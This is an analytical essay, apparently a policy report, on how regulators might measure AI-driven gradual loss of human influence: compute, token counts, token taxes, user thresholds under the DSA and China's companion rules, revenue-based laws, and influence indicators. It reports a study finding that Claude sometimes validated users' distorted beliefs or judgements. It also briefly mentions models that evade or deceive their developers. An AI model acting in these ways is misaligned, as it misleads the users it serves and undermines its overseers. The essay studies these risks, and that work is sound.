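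Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, by Epoch AI's count, so an authority could get data on most of the world's capacity from these five companies. There is no public figure for how much of that capacity goes to inference, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) does not separate inference from research and training. The owners could probably supply the split. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) note in the position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that the large cloud companies already collect data on how much compute a workload uses and whether it is training or inference.

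Much AI computing capacity has little to do with chatbots. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the capacity running at the end of 2025. Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, use much of the rest. By outside estimates, they used about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025.

Token counts are closer to actual use than compute totals are. Google's AI products processed more than 980 trillion tokens in June 2025, and later that year the company reported 1.3 quadrillion a month. In its *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Google said that 330 cloud customers had each processed over a trillion tokens in twelve months, and that 35 had passed ten trillion. Such a customer could be a bank or a software firm that resells the model to thousands of offices.

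Electricity is the easiest figure to check from outside. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Gigawatts measure power at one moment, so a year's electricity use also depends on how hard the machines run. Someone who knows which chips a company uses can estimate its computing capacity from its power capacity. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converted to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also uses satellite images and building permits to follow 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute, which would help an authority check what the largest operators report.

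| Figure | Public estimate | Who could report it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running capacity | 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents worldwide, end of 2025 | Chipmakers and the largest owners | How hard the chips work, and on what |
| Inference compute | None for the world | Cloud companies and developers | Models on an employer's own machines |
| Tokens | 1.3 quadrillion a month at Google, 2025 | Companies that bill by the token | Downloaded models, and software that uses no tokens, such as the Dutch scorecard |
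| Power | Tens of gigawatts worldwide | Data-centre operators and grid companies | AI on ordinary office computers |

Only the token count can easily be converted into a national figure. A data centre in Ireland may run the AI that answers letters for a Dutch insurer, so the number of chips inside a country's borders is a poor guide to how much AI its employers use.

### From compute to decisions

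A simple identity connects total compute to the loss of influence:

decisions displaced = C × s / k

C is the FLOP a country uses for inference in a year, s is the share of C used for tasks that replace a person with a say, and k is the FLOP one such task takes. A person with a say is someone who could have refused, objected or decided differently, such as a caseworker who opens a benefits file. Counting each task as one decision, AI makes sC/k of these decisions a year. This identity is true by definition and isn't evidence about the world, but it shows that an authority must know s and k as well as C.

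All the numbers in the next table are invented.

| | C (FLOP) | s | k (FLOP) | Decisions displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, before | 10^26 | 1% | 10^16 | 100 million |
| Country A, after | 2 × 10^26 | 1% | 10^15 | 2 billion |
| Country B, before | 10^26 | 1% | 10^16 | 100 million |
| Country B, after | 10^27 | 0.1% | 10^16 | 100 million |

In country A, better algorithms let each task run on a tenth of the compute, so employers and ministries hand over twenty times as many tasks while total compute only doubles. In country B, people start generating video for fun. Compute rises tenfold, but the number of decisions displaced stays the same, because all of the increase goes to clips that nobody would have paid a film crew to make. An authority that investigated whenever compute rose fivefold would look into country B but not country A.

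The table slightly overstates the fall in s for Country B, because some generated video does replace actors and camera crews, who can refuse to make a film they object to. Someone would have to decide which clips count as replacing them, and the compute figures would not help.

Total compute can also fall while displacement stays complete. A country has a limited number of benefit claims. Once software handles all of them, halving k again halves the compute for that work, but no caseworker gets a job back. An authority might read the fall as a sign that people were regaining some of the work.

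The million V4-Flash conversations that could stand in for a million officials need about 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The world's running chips deliver 4 to 5 × 10^21 FLOP/s at a third of their rated speed, so the conversations would take about 0.03% of that, far less than the uncertainty in the number of running chips. In a country with a hundredth of the world's capacity, they would take about 3%. Larger models would use more, as would agents that search files and check their own work, but AI could still take over a great deal of office work without a visible effect on total compute use.

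An authority could calculate an upper limit on displacement by assuming that all compute went to replacing people and dividing the total by the compute needed for a small task, but the limit would be too high to rule out any level of displacement. For example, reading and answering a letter with V4-Flash takes about 4 × 10^13 FLOP, so the world's running chips could answer 400,000 to 500,000 letters a year for every person alive.

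### What one task costs

The compute for a task varies greatly from one model to another. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports the cost of running the same data-analysis tasks with agents built on different models, at October 2026 list prices. The basic agent cost $8.46 per task with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about 150 times the $0.055 it cost with GLM, a Chinese model. Using several agents multiplied the cost by 1.7 to 4.0, depending on the group of models. Prices include profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to FLOP, and the cheaper model may do the work less well. But an employer satisfied with the cheaper agent could hand over just as many tasks for less than 1% of the money.

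Counting tokens instead of FLOP removes one source of this variation. The compute for a task is the number of tokens it takes multiplied by the FLOP per token, and a token count ignores the FLOP per token. If a drop in FLOP per token explained the whole fall in k in country A, its token total would rise twentyfold, in exact proportion to displacement. The token total stops tracking displacement when the number of tokens per task changes.

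In tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, used about 17 times as many tokens as its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May's total*. A later Decoder article, *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*, concludes that the 1.3 quadrillion figure mostly reflects computing effort and that token consumption is growing faster than real use.

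Agents make token counts harder to interpret because they reread their own work. At each step, an agent typically sends the model the full record of its work so far, and the provider stores the processed text to avoid processing it again. In the coding runs reported in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), this stored text made up 90% to 94% of all tokens, and the model's own writing about 3%. A provider that included stored text would therefore report ten to eighteen times as many tokens as one that left it out, for the same work. An authority would have to define which tokens count before comparing two companies.

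It is less certain whether token use and completed tasks have diverged across the whole market. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores to estimate how fast AI gets cheaper at a constant level of quality. In a version of the paper from late summer 2026, the price per token kept falling while the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens for each task. This would have been direct evidence that total tokens can rise without more work being done, but the series was short, and two of the three ways of calculating the gap gave intervals that included zero. Zhu withdraws the result in the November version because every interval for the price per task includes zero. The evidence that tokens do not track tasks therefore comes from particular models and agents, where the differences are large, and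 not yet from the whole market.

### The share that replaces someone

Compute per task can at least be measured in a laboratory, but the share s depends on what would have happened without the software, which cannot be observed directly. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) assesses how far economic action is passing from people to AI agents and robots. It relies on investment, adoption surveys, robot installations, data-centre electricity and job projections because comparable data on the tasks that firms delegate to AI, and on how often people overrule it, are "not yet available globally". Gondauri and Batiashvili state that they do not measure delegation.

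Better surveys would not settle every case, because some depend on definitions. A recommender system decides which articles and videos each person sees first, a choice an editor used to make for everyone at once. If every ranking of a social media feed counts as a displaced editorial decision, there are so many that decisions displaced in offices barely affect the total. If none counts, the total leaves out the software with perhaps the most influence over culture. Kulveit and colleagues' argument supports including recommender systems, but it does not provide a way to weigh a million rankings against one refused benefit claim.

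### Token taxes as a way of counting

Taxing something requires a reliable count of it, so proposals to tax AI use are also proposals for measuring it. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on the tokens a model processes, collected at the point of sale. Cloud companies would act as intermediaries between the developer and the tax office, recording the billed tokens and checking the developer's figures. Because each bill goes to a customer in a particular country, the records would show how much AI is used in each country, wherever the chips are.

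The unit itself is awkward. Developers split text into tokens in different ways, so the same sentence yields different counts with different models, and different counts again in another language. Irwin and colleagues therefore want separate tax rates for families of models. They expect some developers to under-report by choosing a convenient way of splitting the text, by quietly substituting a cheaper model or by hiding reasoning tokens. Their remedy has three stages:

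1. The cloud company estimates the token count from outside, without access to the model's workings.
2. If that fails, it charges a standard amount based on average use for that type of model.
3. If that fails too, the developer must open its process to an independent auditor.

Irwin and colleagues concede that the methods for the first two stages do not exist yet, so for now every check would need the third. Like Ansari's monitoring methods, the checks would miss companies that run models on their own machines. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find such companies.

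They also consider a tax on FLOP, which may be easier to audit. They object that FLOP can fall while the work stays the same. If a developer halves the compute needed to write 1,000 tokens of code for a website, a FLOP tax on the job halves, even though the job displaces as much human work as before. This is country A's problem on a smaller scale, and a token tax avoids it as long as the website still takes 1,000 tokens.

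The exemptions would distort the count more than the technical problems would. Irwin and colleagues follow the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood in wanting to tax only final consumption, so a chatbot sold by one business to another would not be taxed. That may be sensible for a tax, but records limited to consumer purchases would miss much of the replacement of staff, such as when a bank replaces its call centre or an insurer automates its claims. Irwin and colleagues would also exempt AI companies below a revenue threshold, which would leave out some of the small providers that a training-compute threshold already misses. An authority that wanted a complete count would have to require reports on exempt sales as well.

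Receipts would also be a poor substitute for the token count, because the tax is a percentage of the bill and so follows spending. According to the part of Zhu's work that he still stands by, the price of a given model fell by only about 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, but the price of a given level of quality fell by about 40% a year, mostly in the few months when cheap new models such as GPT-5 nano arrived. If spending doubled in a year, an authority that corrected for the first rate would conclude that use had grown about 2.2-fold, and one that corrected for the second would conclude that it had grown 3.3-fold. The 40% is uncertain, with an interval from 10% to 59%, and it falls to about 29% when Zhu leaves out six benchmarks whose scores may be unreliable.

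### Effects that appear only in the aggregate

Testing models one at a time cannot reveal some consequences of widespread use, even in principle. In the position paper *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, call these "diffusion effects", meaning the combined effects of many AI systems in use and interacting with one another. One example is monoculture, where a single model becomes so common that its small flaws turn up everywhere. Another is a cascade, as when agents in financial markets react to each other and losses escalate. They consider such effects hard to forecast and even the present state hard to establish.

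This is a reason to look beyond individual models, but also a reason not to rely on a simple total. Suppose two countries use the same amount of compute to process benefit claims. One uses a single model for every claim, while the other has fifty agencies that use different models, and a claimant refused by one agency can try another. Although the totals are identical, the first country is far more exposed to monoculture.

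The identity has the same weakness, because it counts every decision equally. Parents' objections halted the Dutch risk model by using up caseworkers' time. If software had taken over the first tenth of the caseworkers' decisions, objections might still have stopped the model. Automating the last tenth could matter much more, because nobody in the office would be left to be overwhelmed or to object. Displacing a hundred thousand decisions across many agencies may therefore reduce people's influence less than displacing the same number in one.

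Cloud companies could see some of this concentration. Goemans and colleagues discuss monitoring customers by checking who they are, scanning a targeted part of their activity for signs of misuse, and watching for unusual patterns of compute use. They are cautious about all three because of privacy law, contracts, cost and the difficulty of coordinating rival companies, and because nobody has studied the methods' feasibility in depth. Customers who rent bare hardware and run their own models would be hardest to monitor.

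These methods are meant to find misuse, so they are poorly suited to detecting gradual disempowerment. Watching for unusual patterns works, if at all, for tasks that are both dangerous and compute-intensive, such as searching code for weaknesses. An insurer that moves its correspondence to AI over three years produces neither a spike in usage nor a suspicious request. Tracking customer identity is more promising. If cloud companies reported inference by customer and type of institution, an authority could see, for example, that forty of a country's fifty largest public bodies relied on the same model.

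Goemans and colleagues also call for ways to share statistics on model use without exposing private data, so that governments can decide where society needs to become more resilient. A cloud company could produce these statistics for the models it hosts, but the authority would have to ask the forty public bodies themselves whether they still had staff who could overrule the model.

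## User counts, company revenue and direct measures of influence

Cloud companies' records could show an authority which institutions run the most AI, but not whether anyone there can still overrule it. Lawmakers already use some measures that aren't based on compute, mainly a service's number of users and its developer's revenue. Unlike training compute, both tend to rise as people use AI more. Researchers have also proposed measuring human influence itself. The same four questions apply to all of these measures as to compute.

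### ChatGPT and the 45-million threshold

The best-known user-count threshold is in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services. It puts the strictest duties on platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people in the EU in an average month, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

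OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, 3.5 times the threshold. It had earlier reported 120.4 million, while the Commission was still considering what to do (Digital Watch, *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA*). Officials could not decide on user numbers alone, because they also had to determine what kind of service a chatbot is.

Both figures cover only people who use ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that these are a fraction of its users, since many conversations never search the web. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the designation as covering the search function but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the question is still open, because OpenAI must also assess risks from systems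 related to its search engine, and they see a case for treating the chat function as one of these. The chat function matters more for gradual disempowerment. The persuasion experiments tested conversation, and so would any study of people who regularly confide in a chatbot.

OpenAI's duties for ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (DSA) start in January 2027. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the risks that OpenAI must then assess and reduce, including harm to users' mental well-being, to fundamental rights and to elections. Independent auditors will check its compliance, and outside researchers can apply for data. The DSA covers these risks even if they are not specific to the most advanced models, so OpenAI cannot leave one out by arguing that a smaller model could cause it too, although that is a good argument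 under the AI Act.

Vermeulen and Lemoine add that the DSA lists harm to media pluralism as a separate risk, and conclude that OpenAI should assess how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects the visibility of publishers. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is using the researchers' right to data to examine whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. This concern is close to the cultural part of Kulveit's argument. A newspaper whose readers get its findings from a chatbot loses the income that pays its reporters, and reporters did much to expose the Dutch benefits scandal.

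### How many users a service has

Providers count their own users, and the EU has not prescribed a method. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) describes how far apart the results can be. The case concerned Stripchat, a website whose owner, Technius, contested its designation:

1. Technius reported about 31 million monthly users in May 2023. It had removed people who visited from several devices, then taken off another 49% for visitors who looked at one page and left.
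2. The Commission thought the earlier steps had already removed those visitors. It put the 49% back and arrived at about 62 million.
3. Technius revised its method in August 2024 and arrived at about 37 million for the same months.

Two of these figures are below the threshold and one is well above it. In October 2026 the EU's General Court upheld the designation. The court ruled that the Commission could reject a company's figure if it gave sufficient reasons, and that later corrections did not count. Technius could still appeal. The highest count of Stripchat's users is twice the lowest, whereas the Commission allows an error of up to 30% in the training compute that AI developers report.

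Even a perfect user count would miss many of the people an AI system affects. The only users of the Dutch risk model were the department's staff, not the parents it selected. If an insurer uses V4-Flash to answer letters, the customers who receive the replies are not DeepSeek's users. User counts suit services that people choose to open, so they measure influence on culture much better than influence on the economy or the state.

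User counts also give the same weight to someone who looks up a recipe once a month as to someone who lets a chatbot decide whether to leave her husband.

### Business users in the AI Act

The AI Act has its own criterion for economic reach. An annex lists the factors the Commission weighs when it considers designating a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, including the model's impact on the EU market. The Act presumes that this impact is high once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

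That is a low number, since the EU has tens of millions of businesses. Crossing it adds duties for the provider only if the Commission then designates the model. Those would be the duties of the systemic-risk class, which barely address displacement.

The count also gives every business the same weight, so an insurance group with 50,000 employees counts the same as a bakery. A software company that builds a model into a product for 5,000 law firms may also count as one user, although all 5,000 firms use the model. Still, this is the only number in the AI Act that could bring a model trained with little compute into scope because offices rely on it. To make the count more useful, the Commission could ask providers how many employees their business customers have and how much of their work they do with the model.

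### China's rules on AI companions

China's regulators included user counts in a law on emotional dependence, the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July 2026. The measures apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to provide lasting emotional contact, such as virtual partners. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a provider must carry out a safety assessment and send it to the provincial internet regulator when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

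In a country of 1.4 billion people, 100,000 users is about one person in 14,000, compared with one in ten under the DSA. But the threshold matters less than it seems to, because a provider must also file an assessment before it launches the service and after any major technical change. The other duties apply from the first user. A dozen small companion apps with 50,000 users each would therefore all be covered, although none reaches either user threshold. App stores must check that a provider has filed its assessment before listing its app.

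Some of the duties bear more directly on gradual disempowerment than anything in the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Providers must not design a service to replace real social contact, control users' psychology or make them addicted. After every two hours of continuous use, they must remind a user who shows signs of dependence how long the session has lasted. Their assessments must report the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service. Usage time is a better sign of dependence than the number of users, and under these rules an authority collects it.

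The rules exclude customer service, question-answering, work assistants, education and research because, according to the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026), these services involve no lasting emotional contact. The Measures therefore address companionship but not jobs. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a violation endangers life and health, although regulators can order a provider to stop the service.

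The Measures may protect the state's influence as well as users'. Besides banning manipulation, they forbid companions to undermine national unity or violate socialist core values. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people may ask the state to protect them from AI-driven changes in culture and so give it more control over how citizens understand the world. This process, which they call "shifting the burden", weakens citizens' influence over the state. A companion app could therefore repeat only what officials allow, even if it obeys the Measures and leaves its users with more friends.

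Chinese regulators also use non-numerical triggers. According to Han Kun, a separate set of research ethics rules, in force since March 2026, requires outside experts to review three kinds of AI work, including algorithms able to steer public thinking and highly autonomous decision-making in safety-sensitive settings. Such categories can cover small systems, but someone has to judge each case.

### Regulating the company

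A law can also single out companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying rules for the most advanced AI to developers that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or on compute. American regulators have long supervised banks and insurers as whole companies, partly because risky financial products change faster than rules about them can.

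One argument for basing rules on company spending is that compute thresholds can miss small, capable models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini alongside the larger o1. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, and it almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A rule based on company spending would cover both models without anyone having to measure either.

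They also describe cases where it would be hard to say what counts as training compute. If a model keeps learning while people use it, the total might have to include everything the model ever computes. If a developer uses a regulated model to invent a more efficient design, then trains a successor with little compute, a legislature would have to decide whether the successor should be regulated too. American states might decide differently, so a model could be regulated in one state but not another.

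A spending threshold would need definitions too. A bank that employs 300 people to adapt AI models would have to work out how much of their time is research. Developers may also disclose too little. DeepSeek's published cost for V3, for example, leaves out earlier research and trial runs, which the threshold would have to include. Accountants are used to such problems, though, and tax authorities deal with similar ones when companies claim research tax credits.

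For gradual disempowerment, the main gain would be that a regulator could look at everything a large developer sells, including the cheap models that do routine office work. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that perhaps the chief task of such a regime, at least for now, is to help officials and the public understand the risks before they agree on how to respond. Such a regulator could ask a developer how many customers hand whole jobs to its models of any size.

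Ball and Ramakrishnan are concerned with other dangers, such as large cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems that deceive their developers. They explicitly exclude narrow systems that perform one task, such as processing insurance claims. They also want less emphasis on rules about how people use AI, partly because they think such rules discourage companies from adopting it. Someone worried about gradual disempowerment would want at least some of those rules, because they apply to the employers and agencies that decide whom to replace with AI.

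### California and New York

Two American states use both company revenue and training compute to decide which AI developers to regulate most heavily. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on "large frontier developers", which have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model before releasing it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days. Developers above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold have lighter duties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same pattern after amendments in 2026, but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

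Because a company must meet both the compute and revenue conditions, the revenue test reduces the number of companies covered. Its purpose is to exempt start-ups. A company that earned $10 billion from models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would have none of these duties, and neither would an insurer of any size that only buys AI. The laws therefore exempt every company that a 10^26 FLOP cutoff alone would exempt, as well as those with too little revenue.

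The duties in the state laws concern sudden disasters. California's legislators defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They also listed the kinds of incident, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. Like the EU's incident reporting, these duties do not suit a change that cannot be tied to a particular date, so the state laws would do little about gradual disempowerment even if their thresholds covered every relevant company.

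Revenue would be an unreliable signal of influence, because widely used AI can earn little if it is cheap. A company that only answered letters, at V4-Flash's list prices, would have to answer about 1.8 trillion a year to earn $500 million, which is more than 200 for every person alive. Large companies also have other sources of revenue, so Google would exceed the $500 million threshold on advertising alone, even if no one used its AI.

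### Indicators of influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence in each of the systems where they expect people to lose it. They want economists to record AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also suggest tracking who makes corporate decisions, who creates the content people see, and whether people can still understand their laws. The table adds who could collect some of these figures and how each could mislead.

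| Proposed indicator | Who could collect it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | National statistics offices | Cheap AI adds little to GDP even where it replaces many people |
| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Financial regulators, through company reports | A manager who signs whatever the system proposes counts as the decision-maker |
| Spending by AI systems without supervision | Banks and payment companies | A payment record does not show whether a person approved the purchase |
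| Share of widely consumed content made mainly by people | Large platforms | Software may still choose which human work anyone sees |
| Number and depth of relationships between people and AI | Providers of companion apps, or surveys | People may hide such relationships, or differ over what counts as one |
| Complexity of legislation | Parliamentary libraries and researchers | Laws were complicated before AI, and AI can write simple ones |

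The first indicator can miss most of the shift from human labour to AI. Suppose an insurer pays its clerks about $1.43 million a year to answer the million letters that V4-Flash could answer for about $280. If the insurer switched and statisticians measured AI's share by what AI companies sell, they would record only the $280, about a five-thousandth of the change. The rest would appear as higher profits for the insurer or lower premiums for its customers. Labour's share of national income would fall, but it also falls for reasons unrelated to AI.

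Good economic figures could completely mask a loss of human influence. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, GDP would rise and people would stay rich or even grow richer, through investments or state payments, while machines made more and more of the decisions about what the economy produces.

Counting the decisions AI makes measures its influence more directly, but the result depends on what it means to make a decision. At Toeslagen, caseworkers decided every selected claim, so the count for AI would have been zero even though a model determined who came under suspicion. Similarly, a manager who approves 2,000 refusals in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each, yet would be recorded as having made them all. An auditor could check how often the manager changes a refusal, which is harder to fake. But a low rate might also mean that the system is usually right,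 so the auditor would need to slip in some wrong refusals and see whether the manager caught them.

Legislative complexity is the easiest of the indicators to collect, because laws are public. Kulveit and colleagues use it as a proxy for whether people can understand the rules they live under. If a ministry let an AI system draft its bills and told it to write short, plain sentences, the indicator would improve even as officials stopped working out for themselves what the law should do.

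Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that these systems have no external reference point. A doctor can compare a patient's blood sugar with the levels at which other people fell ill. No society has yet lost its influence in the way they describe, so nobody knows whether trouble starts when AI makes 10% of major corporate decisions or 90%. They list such tipping points among the open research questions, along with how changes in one area affect others, such as when companies use AI to lobby governments. Until researchers answer these questions, an indicator can show the direction of change but cannot justify a specific legal cutoff.

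### Conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage* (Sharma, McCain, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) measured loss of influence in about 1.5 million individual conversations from one week in December 2025 on the consumer version of Anthropic's Claude. Two of the four researchers had also worked on the original gradual disempowerment paper. The team used AI classifiers to rate each conversation for three ways it could leave users less in charge of their own lives, and checked the classifiers against human ratings.

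| Risk to the user | Example | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a user's theory that people are persecuting him | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Distorted value judgements | Claude tells a user whether her partner is a bad person, and she adopts the verdict | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | A user sends a partner a message that Claude wrote, word for word | 1 in 6,000 |

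Mild versions were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Rates were highest in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Severe cases are a small share of conversations, but a hypothetical service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

The classifiers rated from the transcript whether each exchange could have this effect, and in most cases the researchers could not know what the user did next. Someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message may simply be bad at writing. The rates are also per conversation, not per person, so they do not show whether many people had one worrying exchange each or a few people had dozens.

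Users tended to rate conversations with more disempowering potential more favourably. A company that used customer satisfaction to judge whether its product was good for people would therefore get the wrong answer. Among conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe disempowering potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why, and the people who leave feedback may have changed.

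This is the most direct measurement of human influence so far, but it only covers whether people still form their own judgements, which matters most for culture. Most of Kulveit's argument rests on a different kind of influence, which people have because institutions need them, and this measurement doesn't capture it. If an agent handled every claim at an insurer, a classifier looking for distorted beliefs would find nothing wrong with the agent's polite, accurate decisions.

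At present, only the company that runs a model can do this kind of study, and it chooses what to publish. That may change for ChatGPT in January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the DSA lets approved researchers request data to study systemic risks, including effects on users' mental well-being. A team could try to repeat the Claude study on ChatGPT's search conversations, if it could do so without exposing what people had written. Whether it could include ordinary chats depends on what the designation covers, which is unsettled.

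### Small employers and downloaded models

Training-compute thresholds do not work for AI spread across thousands of small employers or for open-weight models that people run on their own machines. User counts, company revenue and direct measures of influence differ most in these two cases.

| | Catches the systems that displace people | Moves with human influence | An authority can measure it | Duties bear on the loss |
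|---|---|---|---|---|
| User counts | Popular consumer services, but rarely software inside offices | Partly, for culture | Yes, with large disagreements over method | Partly, under the DSA and China's rules |
| Company revenue or spending | Everything a large developer sells, unless the law adds a compute test | Weakly | Yes, from company accounts | Not under current laws |
| Direct measures | Any system, if someone examines the institutions that use it | Yes, by design | Barely, so far | No law uses them yet |

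A developer's user count and revenue become less useful measures once it publishes a model's parameters, because neither reflects the companies that run downloaded copies. A threshold on research spending might still cover the developer, but the developer does not know who runs the copies and could not take responsibility for them.

Employer size is not a very useful threshold either. A law covering every company with more than 1,000 staff that uses AI to make decisions about people would reach the large insurers and banks. But it would miss a landlord with 40 flats, who can run the same software as a large housing company. Tenants refused by every small landlord's software are in the same position as tenants refused by one large company.

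Direct measures can avoid both problems because researchers can take them at the institution that uses the AI. A survey can cover an office whether it rents a model from OpenAI or runs one on its own computers. A statistics agency could ask 2,000 randomly chosen employers a few factual questions, such as how many cases each supervisor checks in a day and when a supervisor last overturned a result. It could then estimate the national share of employers giving a particular answer to within about two percentage points. Response would be the weak point, since an employer that had handed all of the work to AI might no longer have anyone who knew the answers.

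A sample also doesn't show which employer or landlord a regulator should place under a duty. If it showed that software now decides most tenancy applications, no single landlord would have crossed a threshold, and the legislature would have to impose the duty on all of them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest rules of this kind, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on AI's autonomy in particular fields. They expect these rules to be mostly stopgaps, because the rules give up some of the value that AI could produce, and companies will try harder to get round them as that loss grows. For example, a landlord could comply with an oversight rule by hiring one person to approve the software's decisions without reviewing them.
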